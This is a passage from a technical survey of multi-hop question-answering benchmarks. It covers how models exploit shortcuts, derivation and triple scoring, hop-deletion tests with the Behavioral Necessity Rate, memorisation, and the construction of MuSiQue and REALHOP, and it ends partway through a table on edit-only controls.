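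The 32.61 is the most informative figure. Given one paragraph at a time, the trained model could answer far fewer questions than the ordinary reader, so it had mostly stopped answering without the other half of the evidence. Its advantage on the challenge set is harder to interpret. Training on evidence raised the score by 3.8 points on both the challenge set and the full development set. If the training worked mainly by replacing shortcuts, the gain should have been larger on the challenge set, whose questions shortcuts can't solve.

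### Written derivations

R4C, short for "Right for the Right Reasons Reading Comprehension", requires a system to write a derivation, a set of small statements that together justify the answer, rather than only list supporting sentences. Each statement relates two entities, such as ("Andrew Wood", "is lead singer of", "Malfunkshun"). Because each statement names its entities, a derivation records how the facts are connected, which sentence labels can't do.

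Inoue and colleagues had crowd workers write derivations for HotpotQA questions. Of the 256 people who took a qualification test, 45 passed. The dataset has 4,588 questions with three derivations each, because people describe the same fact in different ways. Other workers could answer the question from the derivation alone in 95.2% of the cases they checked. Ho and colleagues later tested first-sentence bias on a small HotpotQA subset drawn from this dataset.

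The scoring script compares the system's statements with those in a reference derivation. It pairs them to get the highest total similarity, where each pair's similarity is between 0 and 1 and depends on how many letters have to change to turn one phrase into the other. If a system writes three statements, the reference has five, and the best pairs have similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, the total is 1.9, so precision is 1.9/3 = 0.63, recall is 1.9/5 = 0.38 and F1 is 0.475. When there are several references, the script uses the one that fits best.

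The team tested two simple programs that received the correct supporting facts and did not use the question. One extracted every relation it could find in those sentences. The other took the article's title, the sentence's main verb and the phrase after it.

| Source of the derivation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relations in the supporting facts | 11.4 | 52.3 | 16.5 |
| Title, main verb and next phrase | 59.4 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
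| Qualified workers | 77.7 | 75.1 | 75.6 |

Inoue and colleagues conclude that writing a derivation differs from finding supporting facts, because a 20-point gap to human performance remained even with perfect supporting facts. However, a rule that ignores the question gets a derivation F1 of 55.4, partly because Wikipedia sentences tend to state one main fact about their subject and partly because the measure gives credit for similar spelling. A derivation score is therefore meaningful only when compared with this rule, just as a supporting-fact score has to be compared with the rule of marking first sentences.

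### Triples and the answers they should support

The triples in 2WikiMultiHopQA use fixed relations from Wikidata, so they are simpler to score. In the Earl of Exeter example, the first triple gives the 6th Earl as the father of the 7th, and the second gives the 5th Earl as the father of the 6th. The object of the first triple is the subject of the second, which makes the chain explicit.

Triples are much harder to produce than sentence labels. The 2020 baseline of Ho and colleagues had an F1 of 65.26 on supporting facts but 14.94 on triples, and it got the complete set of triples right for only 1% of the questions. Graduate students reached a triple F1 of 75.63 on a sample of 100 questions. Ho and colleagues think the students lost most of their points because Wikidata may list a person under several names while the reference contains only one.

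A system that produces the right triples should at least be able to answer simple questions about them. If it produces (Charles of Valois, father, Philip III of France), it should correctly answer who the father of Charles of Valois is. Ho and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the altered questions mentioned earlier, which replace each bridge question with one of its steps and reverse each comparison question. The table combines their counts for the two systems trained to predict triples, and its last column is calculated from the totals they report.

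| Training tasks | Questions with all triples right | Of these, answered correctly | Of the others, answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and triples | 6,851 | 2,249 (32.8%) | 1,860 of 5,725 (32.5%) |
| Answers, triples and supporting facts | 6,450 | 2,420 (37.5%) | 1,880 of 6,126 (30.7%) |

Ho and colleagues stress the low percentages in the third column, but the comparison with the last column is even more striking. The system trained on answers and triples was equally likely to answer correctly whether or not it had the right triples. For the system trained on all three tasks, the difference was 7 points.

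The counts mix two kinds of question, which could hide a stronger link within each kind. A reversed comparison question has the same triples as the original, so a system that ignores the word "later" would get the triples right and the answer wrong. Ho and colleagues offer three explanations of their own: the system predicts triples by labelling pairs of entities, which is a different task from reading a question; the triples for a comparison question leave out the comparison; and the system ignores the order of the triples, so it never learns which step comes first.

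The result is less surprising given the system's design. The system predicts answers and triples in parallel from the same internal representation, and its answer doesn't depend on the predicted triples. Richer labels make it possible to test whether a system can state the chain of facts, but a correct chain doesn't prove that the system used it.

### Asking for each step

Sub-questions test the reasoning chain through question answering, the same format as the original task. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, built such a test from HotpotQA's bridge questions. A model split each question into two steps, a program filled in the bridge entity, and people checked and corrected the results to produce a set of 1,000 questions.

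One multi-hop question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a movie in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The first step asks for the movie, *End of Days*, and the second asks for the year the band performed a promo for it, 1999. A model answered the full question and the second step correctly, but it named *True Lies* as the movie. It had evidently found the year through the band's name.

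Tang and colleagues tested three systems from 2019 on two-step questions. DFGN failed at least one of the two steps in 60.4% of the questions it answered correctly, compared with 50.4% for DecompRC (which splits the question into parts) and 49.8% for Cognitive Graph (CogQA).

Those figures count only exact matches as correct, so "1986 to 2013" is marked wrong if the reference is "from 1986 to 2013". Tang and colleagues therefore also used a looser measure that accepts answers overlapping strongly with the reference, which lowers the failure rates to between 38% and 49%. The table, calculated from their counts, breaks down the correctly answered questions.

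| Model | Both steps right | Only the first step wrong | Second step wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| DecompRC | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| CogQA | 61% | 25% | 14% |

Only the middle group clearly looks like a shortcut. In these cases, the system gets the final answer right but doesn't name the bridge entity, as in the *End of Days* example. They make up between a fifth and a quarter of the correct answers, with similar shares for all three systems.

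Failures on the second step are harder to explain that way. The second sub-question has the same answer as the full question and names the bridge entity, so it should be easier for a model that relies on matching words. A system that answers the full question correctly but misses this one is probably sensitive to wording, since all three systems were trained on long multi-hop questions and the sub-questions are short. The overall failure rate therefore overstates how often the systems skipped a hop.

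A system that answers the sub-questions correctly may still not use those answers on the full question. It may be able to name the film when asked, for example, but find the year through the band. The DiRe probe complements the sub-questions by testing whether the system needs to combine the facts.

Researchers now run similar tests on large language models. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a model the main question, one of its steps and a set of paragraphs that may include distractors. For later steps, the model also gets the answers to the earlier ones and is told to accept them even if it would have answered differently. This keeps a mistake in one step from affecting the next, so researchers can tell which step failed. *Omanic* (2026), which is also designed for step-by-step evaluation, checks the questions themselves. Its criteria for four-hop questions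 include whether each hop's result is really the input to the next, whether the facts stay accurate when combined and whether the question gives away the answer.

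## Deleting a hop from the context of current models

A deletion test removes the evidence for one hop from a question's context, leaves the rest in place and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. It suits large language models because it requires only another run on a slightly shorter text, with no training or access to model internals. It measures the effect of each missing hop separately, whereas the 2020 probe for disconnected reasoning, which also removed evidence, merged the outputs of several runs into one score.

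### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

In September 2026, Tao and colleagues turned the test into a single number, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). It covers only questions that a model answers correctly with the full context. For such a question i, let H(i) be the number of hops, and let D(i,h) be 1 if the model is still right without the evidence for hop h, and 0 if it is wrong. With N such questions:

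- BNR = (1 / N) × Σ over i of [ (1 / H(i)) × Σ over h of (1 − D(i,h)) ]

The inner sum gives the share of a question's hops whose removal makes the model's answer wrong. The outer sum averages this share over questions, so a four-hop question counts the same as a two-hop one. BNR ranges from 0%, when the model can lose any single hop without harm, to 100%, when it needs every hop.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) includes a good example, a three-hop MuSiQue question that asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. The answers to the three hops are Islam, Ali and Abu Musa Ashaari. The outcomes in this table are invented.

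| Paragraph removed | Model's answer | 1 − D |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia's most common religion | Abu Musa Ashaari | 0 |
| The first convert to Islam | Abu Musa Ashaari | 0 |
| The arbitrator whom Ali appointed | another name | 1 |

The question contributes 1/3. If the same model also gets a two-hop question right after both deletions, that question contributes 0, and the BNR for the pair is (1/3 + 0) / 2 = 16.7%. The BNR excludes questions that the model gets wrong with the full context.

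### An audit of three models from 2026

Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue they removed one whole gold paragraph at a time. On the other two datasets they removed only the supporting facts of one gold paragraph and kept its other sentences. As a control, they deleted about the same amount of background text. They also audited two sets that contain false reasoning chains, FalseCoTQA and a version of HotpotQA with fake paragraphs from Bhuiya and colleagues. The table shows averages over the three models, in percent.

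| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, background removed | Accuracy, one hop removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| HotpotQA with fake paragraphs | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On HotpotQA, correct answers stayed correct after about five of every six deletions. The three models had similar rates of correct answers turning wrong, between 14.8% and 28.9% on the standard benchmarks. Deleting background text hardly changed their accuracy, so the losses came mainly from the missing evidence and not from the shorter context. On MuSiQue, however, 2% to 3% of correct answers turned wrong when only background text was deleted, so a few points of the 27.4% rate there probably reflect answers that would change with any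 edit to the text.

The fake paragraphs raised the BNR without lowering full-context accuracy much. In 2024 they reduced GPT-3.5's F1 by about a third, but the three 2026 models still answered 87.8% of the questions correctly. When the true evidence for a hop was missing, these models' accuracy fell by almost half.

### The rate that a text shortcut would produce

A low BNR suggests that models take shortcuts, but the measured rate of 27.4% is lower than shortcuts in the text would produce. A reader that relies on position, wording or the expected type of answer still needs the paragraph containing the answer, so it should fail when that paragraph is deleted and be unaffected when any other gold paragraph is deleted. Its BNR would therefore be 50% on two-hop questions, 33% on three-hop questions and 25% on four-hop questions. The 790 MuSiQue questions include 430 two-hop, 244 three-hop and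 116 four-hop questions, so its average BNR would be 41%.

The gap is wider on HotpotQA, whose questions have two gold paragraphs. The BNR there is the average of two failure rates, one for each paragraph. Since the average is 16.6%, the failure rate for the answer paragraph is at most 33.2%, so the model kept at least two thirds of its correct answers without that paragraph's supporting facts. Lucky guesses on comparison questions can't explain this. If these questions make up a fifth of the sample, as in the full dataset, and their answers survived every deletion, the model would still have kept at least 58% of its correct answers on bridge questions.

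These models must often have got the answer from somewhere other than the labelled evidence, such as their own memory or a sentence that the deletion missed.

### What the models already know

*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun et al., 2025) tested nine language models on the questions without any context. GPT-4o exactly matched the reference answer for 41% of HotpotQA questions, 35% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 27% of MuSiQue questions. Even the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 26%, 24% and 9%. Stronger models answer more questions from memory. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had an exact-match score of 13.1 on MuSiQue without documents, and GPT-5 scored 25.0. When GPT-5 wrote search queries for later hops, it often filled in bridge entities that no search had returned.

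These scores understate how often a model could answer from memory in a deletion test, because a model without any context has to know every fact in the chain, while a model missing one hop has to know only the deleted fact. Suppose a model knows each fact of a two-hop question with probability k, independently of the other. It then answers correctly with probability k² without context and with probability k when one hop is deleted. GPT-4o's 41% on HotpotQA would correspond to a k of 0.64. Real facts are not independent, since a model that knows an obscure film probably also knows its director, but a model should still answer correctly more often with one hop deleted than with no context.

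A model can also skip the bridge entity. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason over several steps, describes direct associations between the first entity in a question and its final answer. A model with such an association may need neither paragraph. In one study the survey reviews, performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers excluded these associations.

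By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues removed all the documents, accuracy on MuSiQue fell to nearly zero for every model, and they took this as proof that the models rely on the text. But most of the models had answered "Unanswerable", which their setup allowed. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports the effect of allowing this answer on a version of HotpotQA. With an empty context, the system got no questions right under the normal prompt and 67% right when asked for a best guess.

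Tao and colleagues prompted the model to give only the answer, without mentioning that it could decline. Inviting the model to say when evidence is missing would probably raise the BNR without changing what the model knows or how it reads. BNR values from different studies are therefore comparable only if the prompts match.

Model size matters too. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the unanswerable versions of contexts supplied with MuSiQue. Among questions that a model had answered correctly with the complete context, it gave the same answer for only 18.3% to 22.4%. In the audit of the larger 2026 models, correct answers survived about three quarters of the deletions. The two studies remove text in different ways, so the models' knowledge may not account for the whole difference.

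Lei and Liu also compared models from different families. They took key sentences whose deletion had not changed one model's answer and deleted them from the other model's context. In 6 of 10 pairings, this changed the other model's answer more often than deleting an equally long harmless sentence did. A sentence that one model can do without may therefore be essential for another.

### Removing only the first hop

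Huang and colleagues, whose experiments on paragraph order also used MuSiQue, tried to separate memory from the other explanations. They removed the gold paragraph for the first hop, then asked the model the first-hop question without any text to find out whether it already knew the missing fact. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B before and after the deletion.

| Setup | Knew the first fact | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
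|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | no | 26.0 → 20.8 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 29.7 → 28.8 |
| Step by step | no | 40.3 → 14.8 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.3 |
| Fine-tuned | no | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 57.2 |
| Direct answer | yes | 33.6 → 33.3 | 30.8 → 29.0 | 22.8 → 22.8 |
| Step by step | yes | 40.2 → 30.0 | 30.8 → 39.7 | 20.7 → 23.9 |
| Fine-tuned | yes | 57.5 → 52.2 | 40.7 → 41.6 | 54.3 → 54.3 |

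Memory clearly helps on two-hop questions. When the paragraph with the first fact was deleted, the fine-tuned model lost 5.3 points if it knew that fact and 27.7 if it didn't. But even without the paragraph and apparently without the knowledge, it answered 36.2% of the questions correctly, more than half of its original score. It can't have simply remembered many of these answers, because the same model without fine-tuning answered only 8.3% of MuSiQue's questions with no context. The fine-tuned model probably found many of them by their type or wording in the one gold paragraph that remained. No other deletion experiment on MuSiQue's original text comes as close to isolating a text shortcut.

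The model that reasoned step by step lost the most, falling from 40.3 to 14.8, perhaps because having to write out the missing link exposed the gap.

With three or four hops, removing the first paragraph changed little, except for the step-by-step model on three-hop questions. This is likely because the first paragraph is far from the answer in a long chain, and a model that starts at the second or third hop doesn't need it. The small gains after deletion are mostly noise. The percentages for four-hop questions with a known first fact are consistent with a group of 92 questions, so the rise from 20.7% to 23.9% is a difference of three questions.

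The check on the model's knowledge is also imperfect. A model may fail to name a film's director when asked directly, yet connect the director to the film when reading a paragraph about the director. The check would then record the fact as unknown, even though the model's memory helped it answer. The 36.2% is therefore an upper estimate of what the model could answer from the text alone.

Li and colleagues varied which paragraphs a model saw and found that the paragraph for the last hop matters most for smaller models. They took three-hop questions from MuSiQue, showed the model two of the three gold paragraphs with a distractor, and sampled ten answers each time. Qwen3.5-9B had a high success rate only when the two gold paragraphs included the one for the last hop. On chain questions, its success rate was 6% when it saw the gold paragraphs for only the first two hops, even though the prompt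 told it to use its own knowledge and give a best guess.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) reports a similar imbalance inside three models. Removing either passage of a two-passage question reduced the models' preference for the right answer. Weakening the passage with the final fact had a large effect, but weakening the bridge passage had little direct effect in two of the three models.

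A model that always needs the last paragraph and never the others has a BNR of 33% on three-hop questions, the same as a text shortcut. The larger models in the September 2026 audit scored below this level because they often did not need the last paragraph either.

### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues used their audit to design *REALHOP*, a new version of the MuSiQue questions. One example question is, in effect, where a manuscript by a certain man's son is on display.

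1. **Invented names.** A language model replaces the entities in the question, the evidence and the answer. The man becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript becomes *Winter Letters*, and the museum becomes the Harbor Museum. The relations between them stay the same.
2. **Split facts.** It divides some facts into two that work only together. One sentence lists *Winter Letters* under entry E7 of a catalogue, and another gives the Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7.
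3. **Competing paths.** For each hop, it adds a path with a similar but wrong relation that continues to a different answer. Evan Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum.
4. **Insertion.** It writes the new facts into existing passages and keeps the original text around them. The true evidence goes into the passages that held the original evidence.
5. **Checks.** Programs and language models look for missing facts, ambiguous references and unintended correct answers. They drop faulty paths, and the team keeps a question only if at least one complete competing path remains for each hop.

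The team fixed the set of questions before it ran any deletion test, so it could not have chosen questions because models failed on them. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions. In the other two, a pronoun referred to the wrong person.

On the 790 rebuilt questions, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with the full context fell to between 68.5% and 83.5%, which still left enough correct answers to test. The rise in BNR was nearly the same, 66.6 to 69.7 points, on questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. Models kept 90% to 93% of their correct answers when background text was removed, but about 6% when a gold paragraph was removed. Older models did much worse on the new questions. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 62.6% to 17.8% on the 353 questions with results for both versions.

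To see which changes mattered, the team tested partial versions of 73 questions. In this table, the strict competing paths go wrong only at the hop they target, while the flexible ones may also do so at a later hop.

| Version | Accuracy, full context | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and split facts | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, plus flexible competing paths | 89.8 | 85.2 |
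| The same, plus strict competing paths | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| All changes | 82.8 | 91.3 |

The invented names raised the BNR by 35 points and barely lowered accuracy. Most of this increase probably comes from stopping the model from answering from memory, since it can't have learned facts about an invented museum in training. But the names also stop the model from using redundant evidence, because the other paragraphs keep the original names, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

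The remaining increase of 33 points came from the competing paths. An invented answer should appear only in the passage for the last hop, so deleting that passage should always remove the answer. Given the mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions among the 73, these deletions alone would produce a BNR of 41%. The version without competing paths reached 57.9%, so deletions of earlier hops contributed only 17 of a possible 59 points. By this rough estimate, the models still found the answer after about 70% of the earlier-hop deletions. They didn't need to know who wrote the manuscript, because the text described only one invented manuscript in a museum. With a second manuscript on display elsewhere, the estimate falls to about 15%.

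By the same calculation, about 41 points of the 94.4% follow from the invented answers, which no model can recall once their passage is gone. The other 53 show that the earlier hops had become necessary too. The competing paths may also draw a model toward a wrong answer when a true link is missing, in which case the high rate reflects the strength of these decoys as well as the model's dependence on the evidence.

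Tao and colleagues applied the method to FRAMES, another set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with similar results. The three models answered about 98% of 81 original questions correctly, but their BNR was only 7% to 8% before the rebuilding, compared with about 89% after it.

### Separating the causes

A correct answer can survive a deletion for several reasons, and each needs its own control.

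| Reason the answer survives | Design that can isolate it |
|---|---|
| The model remembers the missing fact | Ask for that fact alone, as Huang and colleagues did |
| The model remembers the final answer | Ask the whole question without context |
| Another passage contains the fact | Search the remaining text for it |
| Only one candidate fits the question | Add competing paths, as Tao and colleagues did |
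| The model guesses between two options | Score comparison questions separately |
| The answer stands in a predictable place | Move the evidence as well as deleting it |

Some benchmark builders use the second control as a filter. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, excludes questions that at least two of three models answered correctly without context. This removes questions whose final answer is widely known, but not those where a model knows only one of the hops. Joren and colleagues excluded questions that models could answer without any text, and found that the models still answered some of the remaining questions correctly from insufficient text. The reasons included partial knowledge, guessing, lucky interpretations of ambiguous questions, and mistakes by the model that judged whether the text was sufficient.

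Redundant evidence is hard to rule out on the original questions. Min and colleagues found it in 26 of 100 HotpotQA bridge questions in 2019. A gold paragraph can also lack the fact it is supposed to supply. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports this for 27.3% of MuSiQue's hops. MuSiQue was built from questions that a single paragraph answers, so this share is surprisingly high, and the judgments may have been too strict. But where they are right, deleting the paragraph removes nothing the model needs, and the BNR falls because of the labeling error. HotpotQA has a similar problem where crowd workers failed to mark a sentence that also states the fact.

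The BNR can't measure annotation shortcuts because it scores answers without requiring the model to mark its evidence. It therefore can't show whether a system finds supporting facts by choosing first sentences or by judging each sentence separately. The supporting-fact labels only determine what the researchers delete.

Changing the question, another common test, doesn't separate memory from type matching either. Fang and colleagues rewrote HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals, kept the context the same and measured how often a model still gave the old answer. The rate ranged from 13% for DeepSeek-V3 to 40% for Claude 3 Haiku. They attribute this to memory, but a model that looks only for the right type of answer in the text would make the same mistake.

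A model's written reasoning gives some indication of what it does with the full context, when no hop has been deleted. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,080 answers from six reasoning models by hand. Almost all correct answers came from reasoning that followed every required hop, though DeepSeek-R1 was often right on MuSiQue despite faulty steps. Written reasoning is weak evidence, because a model can write out steps that played no part in its answer.

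Position remains the least tested cause. A model that habitually takes its answer from the first sentence of a paragraph will still find it after an earlier hop is deleted, just as a type matcher does, and none of these experiments moved the remaining evidence. Researchers could combine two existing designs by removing an earlier hop from questions with invented names and running each question twice, once with the answer in the first sentence of its paragraph and once with it further down. If models answered more questions correctly in the first version, and a control with all the hops present showed no such difference, the gap would measure how much position helps a model answer without the missing hop.

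## Building benchmarks that block the shortcuts

Deletion tests measure how much a finished benchmark depends on its hops. Some teams have tried to ensure that dependence while building the benchmark. The best-known attempt is MuSiQue, by the four researchers who devised the 2020 probe for disconnected reasoning.

### Composing questions from single hops

HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote each two-hop question as a whole, and no test checked whether the second hop needed the first. *MuSiQue* gives the example of a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. The context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a reader can answer without finding out that Kurt Vonnegut wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

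A short calculation shows why this gets worse with longer chains. Let p be the probability that a model answers one step correctly when it has the previous answers, and r the probability that it answers the last step without them. A model that follows all k steps succeeds with probability of about p^k, while a model that skips to the last step succeeds with probability r, however long the chain is. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, following the chain is better for two hops (0.81 against 0.70) but worse for four (0.66 against 0.70). The team therefore wanted questions for which r is smaller than p^k. In practice, they required two things of a strong model M, where q(i) is a step, a(i) its answer and C the context:

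- M(q(i) with a(j) blanked out, C) ≠ a(i), for every step i that depends on an earlier step j
- M(q(i), no text) ≠ a(i), for every step i

They built the dataset from the bottom up:

1. They collected single-hop questions, with their paragraphs and answers, from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD. They dropped a question as a likely error if none of five large models got any part of its answer right.
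2. They looked for pairs in which the second question mentions the answer to the first. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) form such a pair. Three automatic checks tested whether both questions meant the same entity.
3. They removed pairs without a real connection. Two copies of the language model Longformer tried to answer the first question without any text, and the second with the name blanked out ("Who succeeded ___?"), given the gold paragraph and nine distractors. A pair stayed only if the models mostly failed at both.
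4. They joined the remaining pairs into chains and branching graphs of two to four hops, with six shapes in all.
5. They divided the questions so that the training set shares no single-hop question, no answer to a single-hop question and no gold paragraph with the development and test sets.
6. They gave each question a context of 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, they searched with the single-hop questions, minus the intermediate answers, and only among paragraphs that are gold for some other single-hop question.
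7. Seventeen crowd workers, selected from 100 candidates, turned each set of single-hop questions into one natural question. They could reject a set if the linked names didn't refer to the same thing, and rejected about 8%.
8. For each question, the team made an unanswerable twin. They picked one of its steps at random and built a context in which the answer to that step appears nowhere.

In the third and strictest step, only 26.5% of the blanked second questions passed, compared with 74.5% of the first questions. The finished dataset has 24,814 answerable questions, and including an unanswerable version of each doubles the total.

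When the team reran the filter on the finished validation questions, using models trained on the final data, 79.0% of the second questions passed, so about a fifth of the links still failed.

### What the individual steps contributed

The team rebuilt the dataset without some of these steps and trained the same kinds of model on each version. The table shows answer F1 for a model limited to one paragraph, a model that sees the paragraphs but not the question, and a model that reads everything.

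| Version | One paragraph | No question | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the connection filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| With a random split into training and test | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

Without the filter, reading everything raised the score by only 1.4 points over reading one paragraph. Part of the change may come from the questions' wording, because a language model wrote them for this version.

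The random split did even more damage, letting a model answer most questions without seeing the question text. Composition reuses paragraphs and answers heavily, and the answerable questions have only 4,132 different final answers and draw on 7,676 gold paragraphs. A random split therefore puts many of the same paragraphs and answers on both sides, so a model can learn that a certain paragraph usually supplies a certain answer.

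The choice of distractors mattered too. In this table, the no-question column gives the F1 for finding the gold paragraphs instead of the answer.

| Distractors | One paragraph | Gold paragraphs found without the question | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 paragraphs, from all of Wikipedia | 42.5 | 77.7 | 57.2 |
| 10 paragraphs, from other questions' gold paragraphs | 28.0 | 34.6 | 54.1 |
| 20 paragraphs, from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 66.4 | 50.3 |
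| 20 paragraphs, from other questions' gold paragraphs | 32.0 | 0.0 | 42.3 |

Drawing the distractors from other questions' gold paragraphs removes the cue that let a model pick out the gold paragraphs of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA without seeing the question. Doubling the number of paragraphs also made the task harder, but it is less clear whether the task became a better test of multi-hop reading. The full-input model was 26 points ahead of the one-paragraph reader with ten paragraphs from the gold pool, but only 10 points ahead in the final version.

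### The results against HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA

The team also had the same crowd workers answer samples from all three datasets. The reader model in the third and fourth rows first selects paragraphs and then answers from them. All figures are answer F1 scores.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Select-and-read model | 74.9 | 79.5 | 47.3 |
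| The same model, disconnected reasoning only | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

A system that never connects its evidence scores 40 points below humans on MuSiQue, compared with 16 points below on HotpotQA and 20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. This larger gap is the strongest argument for MuSiQue, because it means a shortcut can't bring a system close to human performance on the dataset.

The results are less favorable as a share of the model's score. Disconnected reasoning was enough for 92% of the select-and-read model's score on HotpotQA and 80% on both 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. By that measure MuSiQue was no better than 2WikiMultiHopQA, and much of the fall in shortcut scores occurred because the questions were harder for every model.

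The scores by number of hops fit the calculation with p and r. The team's best model, which answers the steps one after another, had an F1 of 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. If F1 is treated as a success rate, a model that succeeds at each step 73% to 78% of the time would get these scores. The model that reads the whole context at once scored about 42 whatever the number of hops. A model that goes straight to the last step would be expected to show this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that this model did so.

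Pairing each question with an unanswerable twin lowered the scores further. In the paired version, as in the team's 2020 transformation of HotpotQA, a model gets no credit for a question if it misjudges whether either context is sufficient. The select-and-read model's test score fell from 52.3 to 34.8, and the one-paragraph reader's fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Part of the second drop comes from the test's design, because a reader given only one paragraph cannot detect that another is missing.

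Since the filter used Longformer, the questions might have been hard only for models of that type. The team tested this with an older recurrent network, a version of the 2018 HotpotQA baseline. It scored 13.6 on MuSiQue and more than 50 on the other two datasets, so MuSiQue was also hard for a different type of model.

### What the construction cost

Questions that a program assembles from existing parts tend to sound unnatural. Few people would ask, as one four-hop question in MuSiQue does, when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region where Philipsburg is located.

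*HopWeaver* reports ratings by five language models of samples from several datasets, on a scale of 1 to 5. MuSiQue scored 3.78, compared with 4.04 for the bridge questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.23 for those of HotpotQA. The rating combines several criteria, so it is only indirect evidence about naturalness, and it comes from a paper proposing a rival method. The same models judged that 91.2% of the MuSiQue questions and 92.8% of the HotpotQA questions really involve several documents. But a model limited to one paragraph does twice as well on HotpotQA as on MuSiQue, so having judges read the questions seems to be a poor substitute for testing them.

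Composing multi-hop questions from single-hop ones also compounds errors, because a mistake in any question or link spoils the whole chain. *ConRAG* (2026), which presents a method for inferring relations across documents, reports that 312 of the 2,066 MuSiQue questions it checked (15%) contain at least one link that no gold document supports. The same was true of 95 of 6,785 questions (1.4%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Excluding the affected MuSiQue questions raised all of the method's scores.

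Word matching also still works on some questions. *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (2024) reports that a student with a background in language processing checked 100 questions from a dataset derived from MuSiQue and found that keyword matching could answer 9% of them. Jiang and Bansal had found that shortcut in about half of HotpotQA's bridge questions, though different readers may disagree about which questions have it.

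The crowd workers cost only about $11,000 in total. Expert checking takes longer. For *Omanic*, which extends MuSiQue's two-hop questions to four hops, ten students spent about 300 hours reviewing 1,172 candidates for the test set, or roughly 15 minutes each, and kept 967. The team also dropped any machine-made question that at least two of four small language models answered correctly. The questions this removes are easy, but they don't necessarily contain a shortcut, because a model may answer correctly by following the chain.

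Filters also become less effective as models improve. MuSiQue removed first-hop questions that a 2021 Longformer could answer from memory, but by 2026 GPT-5 could answer a quarter of the multi-hop questions from memory. Tao and colleagues had to use invented names and competing chains before correct answers depended on nearly every hop.

### When the repair leaves a trace

Unanswerable twins and invented facts both require altering a context, and the alteration may itself become a cue. Han, Kang and colleagues tested this in *ChainCheck* (November 2026) on benchmarks for evidence sufficiency, where a model must distinguish a complete set of passages from one with a broken chain.

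They first made broken sets from MuSiQue questions in three ways and trained a simple classifier to detect them using only surface features, such as length and the number of words the passages share with the question. The table gives the classifier's AUC (chance is 0.5), which is the share of pairs in which it rated the complete set above the broken one, with ties counted as half.

| Way of breaking the set | AUC |
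|---|---|
| Remove all gold passages | 0.959 |
| Remove the passage for one hop | 0.922 |
| Replace the bridge entity in the later passage | 0.568 |

Deleting a passage lowers the overlap between the question and the context, so the classifier could detect most deletions without using the question's meaning. Han and colleagues made these deletions themselves. MuSiQue's own twins may be harder to detect because their contexts always have 20 paragraphs, but they probably share this weakness to some extent.

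Replacing the bridge entity leaves the overlap almost unchanged, but it puts a name that doesn't belong into a fluent passage. On 2,214 pairs made from HotpotQA, Han and colleagues tested a scorer that uses a small language model to measure how probable each passage is. It scores one passage at a time, so it can't follow a chain, yet it reached an AUC of 0.997. The eleven systems they evaluated on these pairs scored between 0.732 and 0.998.

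#### The edit-only control

The remedy is to add a third version of each context that makes the edit without breaking the reasoning chain. In the *Kiss and Tell* question, for example, the invented name "Clara Benson" could replace Shirley Temple.

| Version | Actress named in the film's paragraph | Subject of the second paragraph | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shirley Temple | Shirley Temple | intact |
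| Consistent swap | Clara Benson | Clara Benson | intact |
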